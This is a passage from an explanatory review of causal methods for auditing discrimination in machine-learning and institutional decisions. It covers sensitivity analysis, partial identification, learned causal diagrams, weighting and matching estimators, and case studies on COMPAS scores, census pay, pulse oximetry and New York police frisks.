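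*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* tested the effect of errors in the causal diagram, using 10,000 simulated credit applicants and a lender that directly penalized women. With the correct diagram, changing an applicant's gender along the forbidden routes changed 43 percent of decisions. Deleting the arrow from gender to the decision lowered the figure to 1.2 percent, the same as in a simulation with no gender effect. This drop is almost automatic, since the calculation cannot attribute an effect to a route missing from the diagram. Adding a false arrow to the correct diagram made little difference, raising the figure to 44.5 percent.

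The data must also record legitimate factors accurately. Suppose a lender ignores race and knows applicants' true incomes, and each extra $1,000 of income raises the chance of approval by half a percentage point. Average income in group x1 is $20,000 lower, so its approval rate is 10 points lower. The analyst has only survey incomes, in which random error accounts for a fifth of the variation within each group. A linear regression will then attribute 8 points of the gap to income and 2 to race, so the lender will appear to discriminate. The analyst would need additional data, such as tax records or repeated surveys, to estimate the size of the error.

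Every causal definition needs consistency, no interference, a correct diagram and accurate measurements. The other requirements differ.

| Definition | No hidden common causes of | Overlap | Cross-world assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect, effect on the treated, spurious effect | X and Y, by any route | Both groups at the same confounders | None |
| Controlled direct effect | X and Y; W and Y | Also at the chosen mediator value | None |
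| Natural and counterfactual direct and indirect effects | X and Y; X and W; W and Y | Also at the relevant mediator values | Cross-world independence |
| Path-specific effect | The same, for each mediator | The same, for each mediator | Cross-world independence and no recanting witness |
| Counterfactual fairness | Any variables in the model | Depends on the model | A model of each person's noise terms |

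A complaint about the company's own conduct usually concerns a direct effect, so it needs more assumptions than a claim about the total effect.

### Sensitivity analysis

When an analyst cannot rule out a hidden factor, they can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the finding. This is sensitivity analysis. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In outline, it has four steps:

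1. Assume that a hidden factor of a certain strength exists.
2. Estimate the effect again, taking that factor into account.
3. Repeat with other strengths until the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.
4. Ask someone who knows the field whether a factor that strong is plausible.

In the US mortgage data, Black applicants were 2 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar White applicants to be denied a loan. If having adequate cash reserves, which the records omit, raised the chance of approval by 10 points, the share of applicants with adequate reserves would have to be 20 points lower among Black applicants to explain the whole gap. If reserves added only 5 points, the difference would have to be 40 points. Someone who knows how lenders use reserves can judge whether such differences are likely. Rosenbaum bounds, which researchers have applied to census and police-stop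 data, also test how strongly an omitted factor would have to matter to change a finding.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied the approach to counterfactual fairness. In their law-school example, race affects students' college grades and admission test scores, and college grades also affect test scores. They built a predictor of first-year law school grades that would be counterfactually fair if the noise terms for college grades and test scores were independent. They then allowed the terms to be correlated, as they would be if a hidden factor affected both. For each level of correlation, they calculated what each student's record would have been had the student been of a different race, and how much the prediction would have changed.

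In data on US law students, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near the end of the range. The researchers suspect that a slight error in the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work and searched for the most damaging set of correlations.

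In both datasets, the supposedly fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors at every correlation tested. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the ordinary predictors' scores measured how far their predictions differed from the fair predictor's, not how much those predictions would change with race.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends sensitivity analysis to direct, indirect and spurious effects. A number, Γ, limits how much the distribution of the hidden factor among people observed in a group may differ from what it would be if group membership were assigned independently of that factor. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. The method splits each effect into pieces that each involve only one hypothetical change, finds the highest and lowest possible values of the pieces that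 data cannot determine, and combines them into bounds on the effect.

They also trained prediction models to keep the worst case within a chosen limit. The table gives average bounds from simulated data with a hidden factor affecting the direct route. The bounds on the spurious effect were close to zero for all three models.

| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
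| Fair if there is no hidden factor | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The ordinary fairness requirement removed most of the indirect effect but left much of the direct one. But the bounds for that model's direct effect varied by about 0.05 between runs, so its disadvantage relative to the worst-case method is uncertain. In a second study, of people imprisoned in the US for drug offenses, a standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders than for White offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects are unknown, so the study cannot show whether the bounds contained them. The guarantee also holds only if Γ is large enough, which someone has to judge from knowledge of the setting.

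Hidden common causes are only one source of error. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) built a framework that can also handle measurement biases and combinations of problems. They used it to test parity metrics, which compare predictions or error rates between groups. Across three kinds of classifier and 14 standard datasets, they found that even minor biases in the data could change fairness assessments strikingly. Path-specific effects rely on more assumptions than parity metrics, so there is little reason to expect them to be less sensitive to such biases.

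### Partial identification

When the data and assumptions cannot determine an effect exactly, partial identification gives a range for it, such as the interval from −34 to +16 points for the company with the license. More data of the same kind would not narrow this interval, because its width comes from what nobody can observe.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a method for data in which every variable is categorical. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm first searches for causal diagrams compatible with the data, allowing for hidden common causes. The researchers then discard any diagrams that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining diagram, they draw thousands of models of the hidden factors that fit the data, calculate the effect in each model, and report the range that contains the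 middle 95 percent of the results.

The search is manageable because a hidden factor with a limited number of values can reproduce the records and the effect of interest. If hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

The researchers then examined COMPAS reoffending scores, counting those above 5 out of 10 as high. The table lists the percentage-point effects used in the causal explanation formula. The direct effect for age is the effect of treating people over 30 as if they were younger, so the formula subtracts it.

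| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 with under 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The intervals for age and sex are mostly too wide to be very useful. The spurious effect of age spans about 58 points. For the opposite change, from younger to older, Rho and colleagues report a direct effect between −23.5 and 0.1 points, which just includes zero. Where the records fit several hidden models equally well, the middle 95 percent also depends on the weights the method initially gave those models.

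The precision of the result for race comes from the chosen diagram, which has no causal route from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore exactly zero, and the spurious effect must equal the whole disparity, so its narrow interval is just the interval around the raw gap of 25.4 points. Plečko and Bareinboim used a diagram drawn from background knowledge and found direct and indirect effects of about 6 and 8 points. A court that forbade only those two effects would accept the scores under the first diagram and reject them under the second. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious route should also count as unfair in this case, since it may run through unrecorded factors such as zip code.

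Yan and colleagues address a different gap in the data, which is that an average effect doesn't determine how many people are harmed. At the company with the 5-point direct penalty, changing only the treatment from x0's to x1's lowers the hiring rate from 48 to 43 percent. At least 5 percent of applicants would therefore lose a job through the direct route. The share could be as high as 48 percent if no one would be hired under both treatments.

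The researchers derive the tightest possible bounds of this kind for direct and indirect harm. They calculate bounds for each group of people with the same recorded characteristics and then average them, which gives a narrower range than pooling everyone. They tried the method on Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered housing vouchers to randomly chosen low-income families. The mediator was neighborhood poverty, and the outcome was adults' mental health.

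| Route | Estimated share harmed | Width | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31.9% to 45.9% | 14 points | 27.4% to 54.2% |
| Through neighborhood poverty | 4.2% to 93.5% | 89 points | 0% to 96.9% |
| Total | 33.7% to 48.2% | 15 points | 31.0% to 51.7% |

These figures suggest that vouchers worsened many people's mental health through routes other than neighborhood poverty, although earlier studies found that relocation improved mental health on average. The measure counts any decline, however slight. The lottery assigned vouchers but not neighborhoods, so the direct and indirect figures still assume that no hidden factor affects both neighborhood poverty and mental health. Vouchers are not a protected attribute, but an audit of a lender could use the same formulas. However, the indirect bounds in this study are so wide that they rule out almost nothing.

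### Diagrams learned from data

If experts disagree about a causal diagram, an analyst can try to learn it from the data using causal discovery algorithms, which search for diagrams that fit the statistical patterns. These algorithms are based on different assumptions, so they can produce different diagrams from the same data.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared diagrams learned by four algorithms with one they had drawn up with a medical expert. Their data covered 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The most successful algorithm recovered 10 of the 27 connections between variables in the expert's diagram, even when the researchers ignored the direction of the arrows.

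Replacing the expert's diagram with the one from FCI changed the direct effect of gender from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. With so few patients, neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign could be due to chance. The change in the covariates' roles is clearer evidence that the diagram matters. Under the learned diagram, all but one (a measure of how well the heart pumps) moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect. An auditor who accepted spurious differences but not indirect ones would therefore judge these covariates differently under the two diagrams.

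Agreement with the expert does not prove that a diagram is right either. Nagesh and colleagues relied on a single expert and the medical literature, and their benchmark contains causal loops, which the standard methods do not allow. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, point to the lack of real datasets with a known causal structure around attributes such as race and sex, so they built an artificial one to test discovery methods. A method that succeeds on such data may still fail on a lender's records.

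*Causal Humility* applies three algorithms to a standard US census dataset on income. The PC algorithm, which tests for independence between variables, finds a direct route from sex to income and several indirect ones. Greedy Equivalence Search, which scores competing diagrams by how well they fit the data, also finds a direct route from sex but no route from race. FCI finds no fully directed route from race, sex or age, and only one from marital status. No route from any of these attributes appears in all three diagrams.

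### Limiting the authority of causal claims

*Causal Humility* sets four requirements for using causal findings. Analysts should disclose the assumptions and omissions that affect the result, leave the finding open to challenge where other causal diagrams are defensible, and be able to report that the evidence does not settle the question. Institutions should match their claims and actions to the strength of the evidence.

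The paper proposes a document called a Causal Card, which analysts would send with a fairness finding to the people who act on it. The card lists the diagrams considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding changes under plausible alternatives. It also labels the specific claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution did in response. For the census example, an analyst could write that one algorithm found no causal route from race to income, but not that race has no effect on income.

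The COMPAS results for race would need the same caution. A card could report the 25-point disparity as a fact about the records and note that its division into direct, indirect and spurious parts depends on the causal diagram.

The proposal offers no general rule for deciding which alternative diagrams are plausible enough to count, so a lender accused of discrimination could propose one doubtful diagram after another and call the matter unresolved. *Causal Humility* recognizes that institutions may emphasize uncertainty when it helps them avoid responsibility, and says that in high-stakes settings uncertainty about serious harm may justify precaution. Nobody has yet tested whether Causal Cards change what auditors or managers decide.

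*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* would address part of this problem by requiring an institution to publish its causal diagram, and the routes it considers acceptable, before using a model. The institution could not pick a convenient diagram after a complaint. It could still publish a wrong one at the start, so outsiders would need to be able to challenge it and see how the result changes under their own diagrams.

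## Observational studies I: estimating effects by weighting, matching and decomposition

After choosing a definition and accepting its assumptions, an analyst still has to estimate the effect from records of past decisions. The two groups in these records usually differ in many ways besides membership. Weighting and matching make the groups comparable before the analyst compares their outcomes. Regression instead predicts each person's outcome from group membership and other features.

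Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, combine these methods to test for discrimination. They call a decision rule fair on average causal effect (FACE) if the total effect of group membership is zero, and fair on average causal effect on the treated (FACT) if the effect on members of the protected group is zero. They also use FACE and FACT to refer to the effects themselves.

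### Weighting, matching and doubly robust estimation

Suppose a company receives 100 applications from each group, and region is a confounder. Most applicants from x1 live in the city, most from x0 live in the country, and only the city office penalizes x1.

| Region | Applicants from x1 | Hired | Applicants from x0 | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Country | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |

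The company hires 36 percent of x1 and 58 percent of x0, an observed disparity of −22 percentage points. Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to people whose group is rare among applicants like them:

1. Estimate each applicant's propensity score, the chance that someone with the same features belongs to x1. Here it is 80 percent in the city and 20 percent in the country.
2. Divide the overall share of the applicant's group by the chance that someone with those features belongs to that group. An applicant from x1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the city and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the country. For x0, the two weights are the other way round.
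3. Compare the weighted hiring rates. Each group now counts as 50 city and 50 country applicants, so the rates are 45 percent for x1 and 55 percent for x0.

The difference, −10 points, is the FACE. It averages a 20-point penalty in the city and no penalty in the country.

Matching estimates the FACT. For each member of x1, the analyst finds a similar member of x0 and uses that person's outcome in place of the unobserved potential outcome. The 80 city applicants from x1 have only 20 possible matches, so the analyst uses each match four times. The matched members of x0 have a hiring rate of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 percent, and the FACT is 36 − 52 = −16 points. It is larger in magnitude than the FACE because most members of x1 apply in the city, where the penalty occurs.

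When records contain dozens of features, exact matches are hard to find, and Khademi and colleagues found none in any of their datasets. They therefore used four looser methods. The simplest pairs people with similar propensity scores. The second rejects pairs whose scores are too far apart, and the third picks the person within that limit whose features are most similar. The fourth, full matching, sorts people into small sets that each contain at least one member of each group.

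A doubly robust estimate combines weights or matches with a regression, so that either can correct for errors in the other. Suppose the analyst's regression ignores region and predicts that the company would hire 58 percent of applicants if it treated everyone as x0, when the correct figure is 55. Among actual members of x0, the regression's predictions are 8 points too high in the city and 2 points too low in the country. With the weights from step 2, these errors average 3 points too high, and subtracting 3 from 58 gives 55. If the regression is correct but the weights are wrong, the regression's errors average zero in each region, so the estimate is still correct. Neither model can correct for a confounder missing from the records.

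### FACE and FACT in income and arrest records

Khademi and colleagues applied the methods to two real datasets. The first was Adult, the standard US census dataset on income. They used records for 46,033 people, took a salary above $50,000 as the outcome, and adjusted for 45 features other than sex. The second covered 7,593 men whom New York police stopped in 2014 and recorded as either Black-Hispanic or White. The outcome was arrest, and the data included 73 other features.

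They report yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a man has a 30 percent chance of a high income, an odds ratio of 0.34 means a comparable woman has a chance of about 13 percent, and a ratio of 0.56 means she has a chance of about 19 percent. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

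| Estimate | Women's odds of high income, relative to men's | Black-Hispanic men's odds of arrest, relative to White men's |
|---|---|---|
| FACE, weighting | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.70) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.68) |
| FACT, nearest score | 0.53 (0.41 to 0.68) | 1.05 (0.73 to 1.51) |
| FACT, nearest score within a limit | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.65) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.75) |
| FACT, nearest features within a limit | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.72) | 1.38 (0.97 to 1.98) |
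| FACT, full matching | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.71) | 1.17 (0.84 to 1.63) |

Every estimate for income points to discrimination against women. For arrests, the FACE is statistically significant but none of the FACT estimates is, which the researchers see as a conflict. They suggest that the two measures disagree because the FACE averages over everyone and the FACT only over the protected group.

That explanation is unnecessary for the arrest figures. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, the full-matching FACT is 0.155 with a standard error of 0.171, so its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.49. The intervals from all four matching methods include the FACE of 0.273, and one of the other three methods gives an estimate higher than the FACE. The data are compatible with the same effect in both populations, and also with no effect on the protected group.

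The income FACE is imprecise for such a large dataset, with a standard error of 0.361, about three times that of the full-matching FACT. Extreme weights are a likely reason. The features presumably include Adult's "relationship" field, whose "husband" and "wife" values reveal a person's sex, so anyone whose sex is unusual for their features gets a very large weight. Before matching, men's and women's average propensity scores were 3.35 standard deviations apart.

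The researchers also tested their methods on 1,000 simulated people who faced no discrimination and correctly estimated effects of practically zero. This was an easy test because the simulated outcome was an exact linear function of the features, so the regression could fit it perfectly.

FACE and FACT are defined as total effects, but the analysis adjusts for features such as weekly hours, which sex may influence. Khademi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates probably represent direct effects. The 0.56 estimate therefore compares women with men who have similar jobs, hours and families, and leaves out anything women lose because they have less access to well-paid work.

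### Rosenbaum bounds and null results

Khademi and colleagues calculated Rosenbaum bounds to test how sensitive their results were to hidden factors. The bounds use a number, Γ, that limits how much two matched people's odds of belonging to the protected group may differ. At Γ = 1 the odds are equal, and larger values allow for a stronger hidden factor. For each Γ, the analyst finds the largest p-value the hidden factor could produce (*Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*, 2020). A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

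The method works well for a significant result. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) finds that Chilean pupils who repeat a school grade are less likely to repeat another one later. This finding stays significant up to Γ = 1.34, where the worst-case p-value is 0.049. It would therefore remain significant even if two pupils with the same recorded characteristics differed by up to 34 percent in their odds of repeating the grade.

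A result that is not significant will look "robust" at any Γ, even if a hidden factor is concealing real discrimination, because its p-value is already above 0.05 at Γ = 1 and the worst-case p-value can only rise as Γ grows. Khademi and colleagues describe their arrest findings as fairly robust, with two matching methods holding at every Γ they tried and the others holding up to 8.5 and 3. The limits of 8.5 and 3 are puzzling, because a p-value that starts above 0.05 cannot cross that threshold as it rises. The software may have applied a different test from the regression that produced the estimates.

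*Optimal Multilevel Matching in Clustered Observational Studies* (2014) shows a better way to support a null result. The analyst chooses an effect size that would matter and tests the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the effect is smaller than that, and the analyst can then calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to undo the rejection. With the full-matching estimate for arrests, this test at the 5 percent level could only rule out increases in the odds of more than about 55 percent. It could not rule out a 31 percent increase, the size of the FACE, even if there were no hidden factor.

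### Different verdicts from the Adult data

Khademi and colleagues hold every recorded feature fixed, so they do not have to separate confounders from mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FAIRMIND, software that requires this separation and asks the user to assign each variable a role in the standard fairness model. FAIRMIND then calculates the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects, and a language model writes a report on them. The paper demonstrates the software on a revised version of the Adult dataset, and two of the paper's examples reach opposite conclusions about women's incomes.

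| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Women's excess rate of low income | 19 points | 17 points |
| Main finding | Direct effect of about 16 points | Total effect of 0.5 points |

In the second example, the spurious effect makes up 97 percent of the gap, and relationship accounts for all of it. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is "no substantial discrimination".

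That conclusion depends on treating relationship as a confounder, which by definition is not caused by group membership. But whether a married person is a husband or a wife depends on the person's sex. FAIRMIND's model has arrows from the confounders to the protected attribute, so it treats being a husband as a cause of being a man. FAIRMIND's analysis of race in the same dataset classifies relationship as a mediator. Doing so for sex would move nearly all of the 17 points into the total effect, because native country contributes almost nothing. An auditor would then have to decide whether a gap that arises through marriage is acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser, for instance, counted the effect of sex through marital status as unfair when they trained their income model.

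The second example also lacks the data it needs. To hold relationship fixed, FAIRMIND has to compare men and women in the "husband" category, which contains practically no women. The software adds one imaginary case for each income level to every combination of characteristics, so where there are no real women, it assumes a 50 percent chance of a low income for women. This rule probably also explains why the raw gap differs between the two examples, although the gap should not depend on which other variables the user selects. Khademi and colleagues instead used regressions, which fill in missing comparisons by extending patterns from other categories, and found a large disadvantage for women.

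Averaging over several groups can also produce a misleadingly small effect. Berarducci and colleagues compare two racial groups that they treat as protected with three others. The total effects on income for the six pairs range from −12.6 to +9.5 points, but their average is 0.6.

### Pay in the 2018 census survey

Plečko and Bareinboim also treat marital and family status as mediators, along with education and information about work. Their confounders are age, race and nationality. They use a 2018 US Census Bureau survey of government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women.

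The direct part of men's lead is $9,980, with a 95 percent margin of error of $1,049, and the indirect part is $5,126, give or take $778. The spurious part is −$1,675, give or take $955, but it is unclear whether the minus sign means that this part reduces men's lead or increases it. Under the printed formula, a negative spurious effect would increase the lead, and the three parts would add up to $16,781. A reduction fits the data much better, because the sum is then $13,431, close to the actual gap.

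Plečko and Bareinboim treat the direct part as evidence of disparate treatment. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a survey, because the direct part also includes any effect through unrecorded mediators, which may include an employee's rank or length of service. The survey also covers many workplaces, so it cannot show that any particular employer pays women less for the same work.

The estimated effects also depend on the choice of outcome. In a second analysis of the survey, Plečko and Bareinboim ask only whether a person earned more than the median of $42,000. The direct effect is still large and favors men, but the spurious effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. An ordinary prediction model trained on these data also has a large direct effect in men's favor.

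### COMPAS scores and actual reoffending

Researchers can compare COMPAS's predictions of reoffending with what defendants went on to do, whereas the analyses of income and pay divide up a gap in outcomes and have nothing to compare the result with. Plečko and Bareinboim divide up the gaps in both predicted and actual reoffending between non-White and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. The table shows their results in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-White defendants.

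| Part of the gap | Reoffending within two years | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (± 2.6) | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 (± 1.2) | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (± 1.5) | 3.8 (± 1.6) |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The predicted gap in reoffending is about twice the actual gap, and most of the excess is in the direct effect of race. Among defendants with the same age, sex, record and charge, race makes no detectable difference to reoffending but raises the predicted rate by 6 points. The scores fail the business-necessity test whether or not a court allows a direct effect, because the direct effect on reoffending is about zero.

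This does not prove that COMPAS uses race, because the direct part could again come from an unrecorded factor. The comparison also depends on records of reoffending, which omit undetected offenses.

Some courts might accept age as a factor but not sex, and *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) separates their contributions. White defendants reoffend 2.6 percentage points less often than all defendants would if everyone were White. Age accounts for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4, so forbidding the use of sex would do little to change this part of the gap.

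Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* also tests ways to make predictions fairer. Three standard methods that aim to equalize the two groups' predicted rates all narrowed the gap substantially, but they did not reliably remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Adjusting the data to remove the direct and indirect effects worked better. The predictions then had a direct effect of −0.7 points and an indirect effect of about −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero.

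They then repeated the adjustment with different sets of allowed effects. Forbidding all three effects brought the groups' predicted rates closest together, but the same score then corresponded to different reoffending rates in the two groups. Allowing the indirect and spurious effects left the predicted rates further apart, but it made reoffending rates at the same score more similar and the predictions more accurate. Whether the court allowed the spurious effect made little difference.

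### Cutoffs that enlarge a gap

Courts and employers usually turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, and the cutoff itself can create a disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. A program given only applicants' sex learns to predict a 49 percent chance of being hired for each woman and a 51 percent chance for each man. If it accepts everyone with a chance of at least 50 percent, it will accept every man and no women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

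They therefore split each direct, indirect and spurious effect into the part already present in the scores and the part that the cutoff adds. A court can then apply weak business necessity, which allows the existing difference but forbids the cutoff from enlarging it, or strong business necessity, which allows both the existing difference and the cutoff's addition. In the COMPAS data, the cutoff contributed noticeably to all three effects.

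The estimates behind this analysis combine regression with weighting. For the direct effect on members of x0, the formula is

DE(x0→x1 | x0) = (1/n) Σ [f(x1, w, z) − f(x0, w, z)] × P(x0 | w, z) / P(x0)

The sum runs over all n people in the records, and f is the predicted outcome for someone with the given group, mediators and confounders. The weight makes the average reflect the make-up of x0. An auditor can also look at each person's term to see where the effect comes from. For COMPAS, a small minority of defendants produces most of the direct effect, and the auditor could check whether their cases share a feature.

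### Oxygen readings in intensive care

Path-specific estimates can test whether one faulty measurement leads to unequal decisions. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a doctor may miss that a patient needs help breathing. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these errors affect the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient.

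They used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database of hospitals across the US, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital. Race is X, with White patients as x0 and Black patients as x1. The confounders are sex, age and health before admission. W1 contains laboratory results and vital signs after admission, and W2 contains the oximeter reading, a more accurate reading from arterial blood, and the difference between them. With E for an average, the effect through the oxygen readings is

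E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, W2(x0, W1(x1)))]

In the second term, patients have the laboratory results and treatment they would have as Black patients, but their oxygen readings are generated as they would be for White patients with those laboratory results.

The estimator extends the doubly robust calculation. It uses three regressions, one for each stage from the outcome back to the confounders, and corrects each with a set of weights. The remaining error depends on the error in each regression multiplied by the error in its weights, so it is small if both are nearly right. In simulations, dividing each set of weights by its average made the estimates much more stable.

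| Effect through oxygen readings | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of first ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on whether patients received ventilation is tiny, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on other information for that decision. The effect on duration is larger, with Black patients spending longer on the ventilator. In both databases, this effect was especially large among patients whose oximeter read 90 to 95 percent while their arterial reading was 10 to 20 points lower.

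Leaving the laboratory results and vital signs out of the analysis could exaggerate the effect or even reverse its sign. Some earlier research on oximeters left out such mediators.

The 7.4-hour estimate includes any effect of real differences in patients' oxygen levels as well as device error, because W2 includes the arterial reading. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both sets of mediators, but severe lung disease could easily affect both a patient's breathing rate and oxygen level. The intervals also look too narrow for data of this size. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the records, and intervals this narrow would make sense if they describe the precision of the average across resamples. Estimates from individual resamples could vary far more, in which case even the direction of the effect on duration would be uncertain.

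## Observational studies II: which factors to control for, and who is missing from the records

An analyst estimating discrimination from past records risks omitted-variable bias by leaving out a legitimate factor and included-variable bias by adjusting for every recorded factor. The estimate can also be misleading if people are missing from the records. A police database, for example, lists the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass.

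### Too few controls or too many

Suppose police officers stop 1,000 people from each of two groups. They may frisk anyone they think is armed, patting down the person's outer clothing. For each stop they fill in a form, with a box to tick if they noticed a certain warning sign.

| Group | Share with a tick | Frisk rate with a tick | Frisk rate without | Overall frisk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
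| x1 | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| x0 | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30% |

A regression that omits the box shows a 20-point gap in frisk rates between the two groups, but the gap disappears after controlling for the box.

Which regression is right depends on what the box records. If it records a bulge in the pocket, and people with a bulge are far more likely to be armed, the officers have a good reason to frisk them. Leaving the box out of the regression would make fair officers look biased. But if it records "furtive movements", and people who move furtively are no more likely to be armed than anyone else, the officers frisk x1 more often for no reason connected with weapons. Controlling for the box would hide that discrimination.

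Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate the second error, included-variable bias, with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the requirement because it had little to do with job performance. Ian Ayres, the legal scholar who named the bias, pointed out that a regression controlling for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged. Controlling for neighborhood would hide redlining in the same way.

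A zip code may both stand in for race and carry real information about risk, so dropping every suspect variable does not solve the problem. Ayres suggested keeping such variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level. In practice, analysts find it hard to defend any particular cap.

Another approach, the outcome test proposed by the economist Gary Becker, looks at how decisions turned out. If a lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard, its Black borrowers should repay more often. But the test can make a fair lender look discriminatory. Suppose White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance, and the lender approves everyone above 90 percent. Black borrowers will then repay more often, even though both groups faced the same cutoff. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It arises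 because the average repayment rate among everyone approved is a poor guide to the rate among applicants near the cutoff.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose comparing people who pose the same risk, whatever combination of features produces it. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk, μ, from everything on record. For frisks, μ is the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. The analyst fits this model to people whom officers did frisk, since nobody knows what the others were carrying.
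2. Regress the decision on group membership and μ alone: log odds of a frisk = θ × (1 for x1, 0 for x0) + g(μ). The function g describes how frisking varies with risk, and θ measures the remaining gap between the groups.
3. Test how far a hidden factor could change θ.

The first step uses race and its proxies, but only as far as they help predict weapons. Leaving out the protected attribute can even be unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, for example, so a model that ignores sex will overstate women's risk.

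In the example with the form, "furtive movements" would not affect anyone's estimated risk, μ. Everyone would have the same μ, so the second step would show the full gap of 50 percent versus 30 percent. A bulge, by contrast, would raise μ, so adjusting for μ would remove the gap.

The third step is a sensitivity analysis for a yes-or-no factor that officers noticed but did not record, such as a nervous answer to a question. The analyst varies how much the factor raises the odds of a frisk, how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon, and how common it is in each group, then reports the highest and lowest values of the gap.

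### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers fitted their risk model to frisks from the first two years and used it to estimate the risk of everyone stopped in the last two.

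| Adjustment | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to White | Hispanic pedestrians' odds, relative to White |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Nearly all recorded factors | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2.0 | About 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | About 2.0 | About 1.6 |

If a White pedestrian has a 44 percent chance of being frisked, a comparable Black pedestrian has about a 49 percent chance at an odds ratio of 1.2 and about a 61 percent chance at a ratio of 2.0. The usual "kitchen-sink" regression, which controls for nearly everything on the form, therefore hides most of the gap, because it adjusts for signs such as furtive movements that are associated with race but do little to predict whether someone has a weapon.

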